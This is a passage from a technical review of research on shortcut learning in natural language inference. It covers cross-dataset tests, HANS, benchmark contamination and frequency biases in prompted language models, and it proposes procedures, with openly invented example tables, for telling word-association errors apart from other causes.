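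BERT-base used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base used six, and each model used the same patterns in all three of its training runs. Lexical overlap had the largest effect. For pairs with more than two words in common, removing the overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

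Editing examples can show whether a model relies on a pattern in its training data. One of the patterns that apparently only BERT used pairs a word such as "is" or "there" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, and it is strongly tied to contradiction in the data. Removing it from 78 examples lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 6.8 points but barely changed RoBERTa's in one run, although both models' training data contained the pattern.

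There is less convincing evidence that both models ignored the pattern that pairs words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis. Only 27 edited examples were available, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. The average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed on BERT. The result therefore leaves open whether BERT ignores the pattern.

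Accidental label changes also make the positive results harder to interpret. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited NLI examples clearly kept their label and called the other five borderline, as when "never" became "rarely". If 10% of edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect model's probability of contradiction would fall by almost 10 points on average even if it used no shortcut, and several of the reported effects are smaller than that. The evidence for the "is" and "no" pattern is stronger, because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on the same edits. The system may also remove several patterns in one edit, so each reported effect is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

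None of the ten patterns is a pair of content words such as "pillow" and "bed". That pair is easy to write as code, but 5,000 examples would almost never contain it often enough to pass the statistical tests. A general rule such as "the two sentences contain different words from one scene" is hard to write as code, and Ravuru and Srivastava say their system can't find semantic shortcuts. A researcher could still write the pillow and bed pattern by hand and use only the editing step.

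Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain the models. Their best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of misleading overlap, by 12.6 points to 65.0%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose about 4 points from 74.5%.

### Edits that change more than intended

Some edits make a sentence so strange that the model's reaction has little to do with the suspected shortcut. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which deleting all the nouns from MultiNLI items raised the share receiving one hosted language model's most common answer from 38% to 65%. By raw accuracy, the model kept only 22% of its performance above chance, but it kept 49% after a correction for its preference for one answer. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from that preference.

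Replacing a word usually disrupts a sentence less than deleting it, but can still produce nonsense. Glockner and colleagues give the example of replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. To filter out such sentences, they required any new two-word sequence to occur at least ten times in Wikipedia. Workers then rejected any remaining sentences that were wrong or ungrammatical.

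The crossed design also gives some protection against odd-sounding sentences. If "A man rests his head on a towel" sounds slightly odd, it does so with both hypotheses, and if the oddness affects both equally, it cancels out of the interaction. The design can't remove the effect of an odd combination of premise and hypothesis. A towel and a van are a less expected combination than a pillow and a bed, and a model that answers neutral whenever two sentences seem unrelated would also produce an interaction. Adding sentence pairs that clearly concern the same scene but contain no strongly associated words helps test this explanation.

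An edit can change the correct label without anyone noticing, particularly if the person who wrote it already has an answer in mind. For example, replacing "rests his head on a pillow" with "sleeps with his head on a pillow" makes it more likely that there is a bed, so some annotators would change their label to entailment. Two people should therefore label every edited item without seeing the model's answer, as when reading errors, and without seeing the original item.

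A test set with mostly one label creates a different risk, because a model can improve its score just by choosing that label more often. Chien and Kalita describe a useful check from earlier work, in which researchers train the model on a small part of the test set, then retest it on the rest and on the original data. If the score on the rest rises while the score on the original data falls, the model may have learned to choose the test set's most common label. A set that contains each word pair under all three labels avoids much of the problem, since always giving the same answer would be right only a third of the time.

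## Testing on other data, and why the shortcut fails there

Instead of writing test items, a researcher can test a model on out-of-distribution data, which was collected in a different way or from a different source than the training data. A benchmark's own test set is poorly suited to detecting an association shortcut. SNLI's training and test examples come from the same writing task, so if most training examples with "snow" and "snowman" are neutral, most test examples with them will be too. A model that has learned only this pattern will appear to understand the sentences. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, makes the same objection to training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the other 20%. It recommends also testing on at least one other dataset.

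A benchmark's test set contains some exceptions to the rule, but usually too few to notice. If 60 of SNLI's 550,000 training examples contained "snow" and "snowman", a test set of 10,000 would contain about one such example.

Pooling exceptions to many such rules helps. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, selected examples for which a model that ignores word order gave a high probability to one wrong label. The ordinary test had barely separated models that use word order from models that don't. Shuffling the words of ESIM's training sentences lowered its accuracy on SNLI only from 88.2% to 86.8%, and removing the layers that read words in order lowered it to 82.4%. On the selected examples, models that use grammatical structure did best, followed by those that read words in sequence and then those that ignore word order.

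### How the accuracy of a rule changes

Suppose a model answers neutral whenever the premise contains "snow" and the hypothesis contains "snowman". Since it always gives the same answer, its accuracy on these items is simply the share of them that are neutral:

accuracy of the rule = (items with the pair and label L) / (items with the pair)

The table gives invented shares for a benchmark and for a second dataset, whose premises come from winter craft instructions and usually describe someone building a snowman.

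| Items with "snow" and "snowman" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| New data | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Using this rule, the same model is right 60% of the time on the benchmark and 20% on the new data, which is worse than guessing. A model that instead treated the association as a sign of entailment would improve from 25% to 70%, so a good score on new data doesn't rule out a shortcut.

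A real model would probably follow the rule only some of the time. If it does so for a share q of the items, and otherwise reads the sentences with accuracy a, then:

accuracy = q × (accuracy of the rule) + (1 − q) × a

With q at 0.5 and a at 0.9, accuracy falls from 75% to 55%, half the loss of the pure rule. (This assumes that whether the model follows the rule has nothing to do with the correct label.)

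The overall score may hardly change. If 5% of the items in each dataset contain a word pair for which the model has such a rule, a 40-point loss on those items lowers the overall score by only 2 points. Items with suspected pairs therefore need a separate score.

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derived when a simple classifier would adopt a shortcut. The classifier has a stable input, whose relation to the label is the same in every dataset, and a shortcut input, whose relation to the label varies. If the stable input is imperfect, the classifier switches entirely to the shortcut once the shortcut is right more often in training than the stable input.

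In one of Li's examples, the stable input is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. On a new dataset where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the classifier is still more accurate than the stable input alone. On another, where the shortcut is right 35% of the time, the classifier fails badly. If the stable input were always right, the classifier would still give the shortcut some weight but make no errors because of it. Li acknowledges that language models are far more complicated than this, but the result suggests that the models relying on a rule with 60% accuracy would mostly be ones that read such sentences badly.

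### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Accuracy can also fall on new data for reasons that have nothing to do with misleading pairs:

- The word pairs may be new, which was a large handicap for ESIM in the one-word replacement test described earlier.
- The genre may be new. Telephone conversations contain constructions that photo captions rarely do.
- The labelling convention may differ. Without SNLI's one-scene convention, many of its contradictions would be neutral.

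Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, and also tested them on SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs generated automatically from descriptions of images and videos. Accuracy was on average 24.9 points lower when the training and test data came from different benchmarks. The table shows results for three of the models.

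| Training data | Test data | ESIM | KIM | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4% | 68.5% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9% | 50.9% | 55.0% |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated each drop from the model's score on the benchmark it was trained on. By that measure, BERT lost only 3.6 points when it was trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI. But SNLI is an easier test, and BERT scored 90.4% on it after training on SNLI, 10 points higher than after training on MultiNLI. On the MultiNLI test, BERT scored 8.5 points lower after training on SNLI than after training on MultiNLI, compared with the 14.9-point drop by their measure.

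Their conclusion that training on several genres helps depends on which scores are compared. They base it on accuracy dropping less when a model trained on MultiNLI is tested on SNLI than in the reverse case. That advantage disappears when the test set is held constant. ESIM scores 21.6 points lower on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI, and 17.6 points lower on MultiNLI when trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI.

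On SICK, BERT scored between 55% and 59% depending on its training data, about what a model would get by always choosing SICK's most common label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that contradiction has a narrower meaning in SICK, closer to logical contradiction. In one pair, a young child is running over fallen leaves in the premise and lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves in the hypothesis. SICK's label is neutral, since these could be two children. BERT, trained on SNLI, predicted contradiction, which would be correct under SNLI's convention. SICK's labels aren't consistent about this, though. A pair with a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide is labeled contradiction, although these could also be two children.

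Two of the errors that models trained on MultiNLI made on SNLI involve associated words. In the first, several men at a bar watch a sports game on television, and BERT predicted entailment for the hypothesis that they are at a baseball game. This looks like an association error, although the two sentences also share the word "game". In the second, a man with a book stands in front of a chalkboard, and the hypothesis is that a person is in a classroom teaching. Another model predicted contradiction, but SNLI's label is entailment. Strictly, the pair is neutral, so the annotators made the inference from associated words, and a model using the shortcut would have matched their label.

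### Comparisons that defeat word-level rules

Because two benchmarks differ in many ways at once, it helps to construct test data that isolates one difference. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained InferSent on SNLI, where it scored 84.8%, then tested it on about 44,000 generated pairs of comparisons with a vocabulary close to SNLI's. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man". These two hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order gives them the same answer and gets at most one right.

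| Difference between the sentences | InferSent's usual answer | Related pattern in SNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order at most | entailment | of the 1,000 pairs with the most overlap, 8.5% are contradictions | 50.4% |
| "More" in one, "less" in the other | contradiction | of pairs containing opposites, 61.2% are contradictions | 50.4% |
| "Not" in the hypothesis | contradiction | of pairs containing a negation, 58.4% are contradictions | 45.2% |

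The second row closely matches the derivation above. The rule that opposites mean contradiction is right 61.2% of the time in SNLI but exactly half the time in these comparisons, and InferSent scored almost exactly half.

The evidence is less clear for the 10,000 SNLI pairs with the highest overlap, which most resemble the comparisons. Dasgupta and colleagues report that when these pairs contain opposites, 28.9% are contradictions and 34.3% are entailments. But their other figures for the same subset imply that contradictions are about three times as common as entailments, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

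After training on SNLI and 40,000 comparisons together, InferSent got nearly all the new comparisons right and kept its accuracy on SNLI. So the network could learn the pattern, but little in SNLI required it to. But the new comparisons followed the same templates as the training ones, so this result doesn't show a general understanding of word order. The study also included no thematic pairs like pillow and bed.

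### What a HANS score measures

HANS, which came up earlier as a test of misleading overlap, is probably the best-known test for shortcuts in NLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated its 30,000 examples from templates to test three rules that a model might have learned:

- A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails when "The doctor was paid by the actor" is followed by "The doctor paid the actor".
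- A premise entails any unbroken sequence of its words. This fails when "The doctor near the actor danced" is followed by "The actor danced".
- A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is followed by "The artist slept".

In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples support the first rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time, compared with half the time in HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. The models got almost all the entailments right, but in most cases they got less than 10% of the non-entailments right. BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

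HANS doesn't test word association, because no item depends on a link between a premise word and a different hypothesis word. McCoy and colleagues also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model couldn't find the answer by judging which hypothesis sounds more likely. A model that always inferred "bed" from "pillow" could still get a perfect score. A poor score is evidence that a model relies on overlap, but not evidence about whether it also relies on associated words.

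A good result on one part of HANS doesn't even carry over to the other parts. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT models trained on MultiNLI that differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer. The models fell into two groups, and those that did well on the grammatical-unit items tended to be in the group that relied on lexical overlap. A finding about one trained model may therefore not hold after retraining.

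Nie and colleagues found a similar lack of transfer when they trained ESIM on examples with swapped subjects and objects. Its accuracy on new examples of that kind rose from 2.1% to 99.1%. On examples with an adjective moved from one noun to another, it rose from 4.8% to only 6.5%.

### Cross-dataset results from 2025 and 2026

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this more broadly. They trained language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. These included HANS; PAWS, which tests paraphrases with rearranged words; and ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

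| Test data | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did better on SciTail, while OLMo2 did better on the three adversarial sets, so which model seems to generalise better depends on the test set.

Boglioni and colleagues also recorded accuracy throughout training and calculated how much better or worse a model did on each dataset than its accuracy on the training benchmark would predict. These differences rose and fell together for some pairs of datasets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the pattern changed from model to model.

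The study has a serious gap in how it tests association shortcuts, because the researchers removed all neutral examples, since the datasets have different labelling policies. Neutral examples, such as the pillow and snow ones, would most clearly show that a model mistakes association for entailment. With only 128 training examples, the models also can't have learned many word pairs from SNLI, so any associations they used probably came from their earlier training on general text.

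Transfer between datasets can also succeed. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) introduced INLI, a dataset about implied meaning that draws on four sources. A model trained on three of them did better on the fourth, NormBank, than GPT-4 or Claude 3 did when prompted with examples from all four. This is good evidence that the model learned something that applies beyond its training sources. But the four parts belong to the same dataset and may be written in similar ways, in which case some cues would transfer too.

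*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* compares how much accuracy models keep on two benchmarks after every noun is deleted. RoBERTa-base kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa-large kept 24% on ANLI. The two models had different training data, so the benchmarks may not explain the whole difference. Pairs like "pillow" and "bed" can't explain the remaining accuracy, since both words are nouns and would have been deleted. The result suggests that MultiNLI has other cues that are largely missing from ANLI, and losing those cues could be why a model's accuracy drops from MultiNLI to ANLI.

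### Telling a shortcut from other causes

When accuracy falls on new data, it helps to compare items that contain associated words with similar items that don't. The two groups should match in correct labels, word overlap, length, and how common their words are in the training data. The table gives two invented results, and each percentage is based on 200 items.

| | Items with associated words | Items without | Extra loss |
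|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 88% on the benchmark, 58% on new data | 90% on the benchmark, 84% on new data | 24 points |
| Result B | 88% on the benchmark, 73% on new data | 90% on the benchmark, 75% on new data | 0 points |

In result A, the standard error of the extra loss is about 5.4 points, so the true value is probably between 13 and 35 points. The associated words, or something that goes with them, account for most of the drop. In result B, the genre or unfamiliar language is a better explanation, but the model could still have a shortcut if the pairs have much the same labels in both datasets.

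The new errors in result A should also match the suspected rule. If the rule is that the pair means neutral, most of them should be neutral answers. Unfamiliar word pairs could also cause errors, so the group without associated words should include pairs that are just as rare in training, such as "pillow" and "van".

New words alone don't necessarily lower a model's accuracy much. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced words that the premise and hypothesis share, such as "girl", and left the reasoning and the overlap unchanged. Average accuracy stayed close to that on the original items. Each replacement was at least as likely in context as the original word, according to a language model, so this was a mild test of unfamiliarity.

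Zgreabăn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models generalise poorly, because accuracy fell below its original level once they counted an item as correct only if the model got more than about half of its variants right. This drop is less damning than it sounds. Average accuracy on the variants is the average of the scores at all thresholds. If that average matches the original accuracy, a model that gets some variants of an item right and others wrong will score below the original at the stricter thresholds. The results do show that a model's answer can depend on which word fills a slot.

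A change of labelling convention is harder to rule out, because it can produce the same numbers as result A. Suppose a new dataset contains 100 items with "dog" in the premise and "cat" in the hypothesis. All are contradictions under SNLI's convention, but 60 are neutral under the new one. A model that correctly learned SNLI's convention would answer contradiction every time and score 40%, while its accuracy on items without such word pairs might barely change.

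Researchers can fix this by relabelling a sample of the new items under the benchmark's convention, with the same safeguards as for edited items. If the score on the dog and cat items then rises to nearly 100%, the convention caused the drop, but if it stays low, a shortcut becomes more likely. The same check works for entailment, where one dataset's annotators may accept that a man at a chalkboard is teaching and another's may not.

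When relabelling is too expensive, merging neutral and contradiction into one label is better than deleting the neutral items. McCoy and colleagues did this for HANS because the distinction was often unclear. Merging removes disputes about whether two sentences describe the same scene, and it keeps the pillow and bed items usable, since a model that answers entailment for them is still wrong. But it would hide a shortcut that makes a model answer contradiction when the correct label is neutral, as "couch" did in the crafts example.

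## Testing large language models on inference

In most of the studies so far, the models learned NLI from labelled sentence pairs, but a large language model can attempt the task from a prompt alone. The prompt in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, for example, contains both sentences and a request for a one-word answer on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

Counting word pairs is much less useful for a prompted model. The model learns its word associations mostly from general text, not from annotators' habits, so the label that "snow" and "snowman" usually have in SNLI may not predict its answer. Developers rarely publish all of that text, and most of it has no entailment labels to count. The text may also include the benchmark, so a correct answer could come from memorization.

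### Associations from general text

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, showed that such associations affect what models write. When they asked GPT-4o to continue "He likes yellow. He works as a", it wrote "school bus driver". They compared the continuations of 109 prompts like this one with those of control prompts that left out the key word, here "yellow". Their leak rate is the percentage of cases where the continuation of the prompt with the key word is closer in meaning to that word than the control continuation is. It should be 50% if the word has no effect. Across 13 GPT and Llama models, it was between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

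The 50% baseline is debatable, because someone who reads "He likes koalas" before "His favorite food is" may reasonably expect the two sentences to be connected. Continuing a text is also a different task from judging what follows from it. A model could write about a snowman after a sentence about snow and still classify the snowman as only a possibility.

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the models Pythia and OLMo 3 on word puzzles, such as finding the word that links "print", "berry" and "bird" ("blue"). The models did poorly, and their answers seemed biased toward words that often occur near the clues in ordinary text. This too is evidence of strong associations, but not of mistaken inferences.

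### Remembered facts and common words

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found two other tendencies that can look like an association shortcut. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all now old models, on the Levy/Holt dataset, whose sentences each contain one verb phrase and two entities, as in "Google bought YouTube".

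The first tendency, attestation bias, is to answer "entailment" when the model already takes the hypothesis to be true. McKenna and colleagues asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise. They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that almost no premise entailed its hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had labelled true, compared with 18.8% of the others. The researchers found that 9.6% of the new premises did entail their hypotheses, which is too few to explain the gap unless the model had labelled nearly all of those hypotheses true.

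The second tendency is to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis's verb phrase is more common than the premise's. McKenna and colleagues estimated these frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books. To prevent remembered facts from affecting this test, they replaced the entities with placeholders such as "location X".

The table shows how many times more often each model wrongly answered entailment when the bias favoured that answer. It also compares the models' scores on the original items where the bias points to the correct label and those where it points to the wrong one. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

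| Model | Wrong entailments, hypothesis taken as true | Performance, bias right and wrong | Wrong entailments, hypothesis phrase more common | Performance, bias right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 times | 65.5, 8.1 | 1.6 times | 42.1, 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times | 85.0, 10.8 | 1.8 times | 53.5, 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 times | 79.1, 31.5 | 2.0 times | 63.3, 53.0 |

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. On the items with random premises, its two rates of wrong entailment answers fell from 41.3% to 39.0% and from 18.8% to 17.6%, so the ratio between them stayed at 2.2.

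McKenna and colleagues also replaced the entities with random ones of the same type, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original entities, 66.5% with rarely mentioned replacements and 55.3% with frequently mentioned ones. The researchers conclude that models use names to look up remembered facts. But the replacements also produced odd claims, such as Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples, and a model may be less likely to affirm an implausible hypothesis even if it isn't looking up a fact.

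Both tendencies differ from word association. Attestation bias depends on the hypothesis and needs no particular word in the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it resembles a hypothesis-only cue but comes from a model's original training instead of from a labelled dataset. The bias is unlikely to explain an error on "A man is in bed", which isn't a fact about anyone in particular.

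The frequency effect involves both sentences, but it depends on how common each phrase is, not on how often the two occur together. The pillow example is ambiguous because being in bed is probably a more common phrase than resting one's head on a pillow, so both the frequency effect and the association would favour entailment. The snow example separates the two better. Building a snowman is probably a rarer phrase than playing in the snow, so the frequency effect would work against entailment, while the association would still favour it.

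Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the frequency effect in newer models. Llama 3 70B scored 84.3 when frequency pointed to the correct label and 70.6 when it pointed to the wrong one. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.5 and 65.0. These scores are areas under a curve and, unlike those in the table above, are not adjusted for chance. Frequency is partly a legitimate clue, because general verbs tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "whisper" entails the more common "talk".

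Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on inference data made the models rely more on frequency, since it widened the gap between their scores on items that frequency helps with and their scores on the other items. For the three smaller models, most of the widening came from better scores on the first group. Mistral 7B improved from 65.3 to 83.6 on that group and from 57.2 to 58.8 on the other items, so the training mostly helped where frequency did, but it didn't make the model worse elsewhere.

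### Splitting a hypothesis into smaller claims

A model can label a pair correctly without understanding each part of it. To check this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test examples into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. In one example, the premise is that two young men are climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing it to get their Frisbee down. The claims include "There are people climbing a tree", which the premise entails, and "There are two people who are brothers", which it neither entails nor contradicts.

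The answers for the claims should fit the answer for the whole hypothesis:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every claim.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one claim.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one claim must be neutral, and the rest must be neutral or entailed.

Llama 3 8B generated the claims, and the researchers judged each model only on claims that the model itself labeled as following from the hypothesis. The table shows how often the six models' answers followed these rules.

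| Model | SNLI accuracy | Consistent overall | Consistent when wrong about the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 46.9% |

An inconsistency shows that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but not which one or why. Some claims are awkward to judge, such as "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree". Deriving the overall label from the separate claims was also less accurate than asking about the whole hypothesis, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 88.5% to 81.9%. The claims may therefore be harder to judge than the whole hypothesis, and some inconsistencies may come from errors on the claims rather than from a shortcut on the hypothesis.

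The rules can also miss an association error. For example, the premise might be that a man rests his head on a pillow, and the hypothesis "A tired man is in bed". A model might correctly label this neutral because the premise doesn't establish that he is tired, but wrongly label "The man is in bed" as entailed. Those answers are consistent, since a neutral hypothesis may contain entailed claims. Splitting hypotheses still helps find association errors, but each claim needs its own correct label.

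### Whether models have seen the benchmarks

SNLI and MultiNLI have been online for years, so a model's original training text may include them. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked whether test items shared sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with the training text of two models they had built. They then compared the models' scores on the whole benchmark with their scores on the items without such overlap. Many SNLI and MultiNLI items overlapped, but removing them hardly changed the scores.

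This is better evidence about the 70-billion-parameter model than about the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model never scored above chance on SNLI or MultiNLI during this training, so it had no high score that memorization could explain. Madaan and colleagues suspect that much of the overlap comes from premises, which came from public sources. Finding a premise in the training text doesn't show that the hypothesis and label were there too.

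*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports a similar pattern for OLMo 2's public training text, which the study used as a stand-in for OLMo 3's. The text contained 21% of the MultiNLI premises but only 18 of 448 long hypotheses. The study then tested whether four models did better on damaged versions of an item, such as one without its nouns, if the premise was in that text. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, and these differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about 4. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but the search would have missed paraphrased copies.

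Old benchmarks are poorly suited to finding association errors, even in models that never saw the benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI and found that every one involved some ambiguity. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same answer as the model.

### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* also tested eight language models on new sentence pairs. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. One followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The table shows accuracy on the intact sentences and the percentage of above-chance performance that remained after words were deleted. Each cell lists the result for the MultiNLI style first.

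| Model | Accuracy on intact items | Kept without nouns | Kept with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0%, 97.3% | 72%, 47% | 49%, 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4%, 98.0% | 75%, 57% | 50%, 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2%, 94.6% | 73%, 54% | 59%, 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8%, 98.0% | 54%, 45% | 50%, 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2%, 94.6% | 60%, 51% | 56%, 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4%, 96.6% | 53%, 49% | 46%, 70% |
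| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2%, 93.2% | 52%, 37% | 42%, 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2%, 93.9% | 50%, 42% | not tested |

Every model kept more of its performance without nouns on the MultiNLI-style items. When the study kept only nouns and verbs, this advantage reversed, because the deleted words included cues such as "not". The models can't have memorised these items, so the study concludes that the models use cues in the hypothesis.

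The last column is this study's closest test of word association. The seven models tested this way still labelled about 73% to 79% of the cue-free items correctly when given only the nouns and verbs. This doesn't show that they used a shortcut. They could have associated words across the two sentences, but they could also have worked out what the sentences probably meant, as a person could from "man rests head pillow" and "man stands kitchen".

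High accuracy on the intact items doesn't rule out an association shortcut. The researchers kept only pairs where every annotator chose the intended label and nobody reported a problem. If an annotator had inferred "bed" from "pillow", the researchers would have removed that pair, although such pairs are the most useful for detecting the shortcut.

Grok 4.7 is the only model in the study that reasons before it answers. On the older benchmarks without nouns, it kept 43% of its performance on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, while every other model kept far more on MultiNLI than on ANLI. On the new items, however, Grok 4.7 too did better without nouns in the MultiNLI style than in the ANLI style. One model is too little evidence to say whether reasoning reduces the use of cues. An earlier reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did well on the inference questions in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), but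 those test the meanings of grammatical constructions, not associated words.

We found no test of models from 2025 or 2026 that isolates associated but non-entailing word pairs, and no scores for these models on the one-word replacements of Glockner and colleagues, though either may exist. It is therefore an open question whether, and how often, current models infer "bed" from "pillow".

### A procedure for prompted models

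The crossed test described earlier, with "pillow" or "towel" in the premise and "bed" or "van" in the hypothesis, also works for prompted models. The following additions help rule out explanations that matter more for these models.

A model is unlikely to remember a test item, or a fact about the person in it, if the sentences are new, unpublished and about unnamed people. It will still associate "pillow" with "bed", because it learned that association elsewhere. An error that occurs on an old benchmark but not on new sentences of the same kind is probably caused by memory or by something specific to the benchmark. People should write the new sentences, or at least check them for cues, because hypotheses written by language models often contain strong cues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis correctly labelled 65.5% of the new MultiNLI-style items,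 compared with 54.3% of MultiNLI itself. The test set should also include pairs like snow and snowman, where the hypothesis has the rarer phrase.

McKenna and colleagues considered eight prompt templates and used the one that worked best for each model and dataset. This is reasonable for measuring a model's ability, but a claim that a model uses a shortcut is stronger if the error occurs with most wordings. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) includes five wordings, some of which ask for "entailment" or "other" and some for "yes" or "no". Examples in a prompt can also change what a model counts as entailment. One example in that study treats "I am friendly" as following from "I am open", which is plausible but not certain. A model that followed this example might reasonably infer "bed" from "pillow".

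One wording of the prompt should therefore state that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. If the errors disappear with that wording, the model may have been using a looser definition of entailment. If they remain, a looser definition is a less likely cause, but the model may not have followed the instruction.

The test should also include a wording that reverses the expected answer. *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) uses "antipatterns" such as "It is not sure that [hypothesis] just because [premise]". With a prompted model, it is simpler to ask whether the premise could be true and the hypothesis false. For the pillow item, the correct answer to this question is yes, so a model that always says yes would get it right but get the usual question wrong. If a model's answers to the two questions contradict each other, a bias toward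 one answer may be affecting them more than the word pair is.

**Premise removed and invented words.** The table gives made-up rates of wrong entailment answers for three models, with 200 items per row. The correct label is always neutral. In the last three rows, "dax" replaces "pillow" and "wug" replaces "bed", and two of the prompts also state how the invented words are related.

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
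|---|---|---|---|
| "Pillow" and "bed" | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| No premise | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| "Dax" and "wug" | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| "Daxes are usually in wugs" | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| "Daxes are rarely in wugs" | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Model B answers "entailment" about half the time regardless of the premise and the words, so the association explains little of its error rate. Model C treats what is usually true as certain, even with words absent from its training data, so this doesn't require an association learned in training. The "rarely" version puts the same two words together, which shows that model C responds to the statement's meaning and not just to the words appearing side by side.

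Model A makes the error only with the real words, as it would if it had learned an association between them. It could also be using its knowledge of where people keep pillows, which it can't apply to the invented words. Its low error rate after the "usually" statement makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

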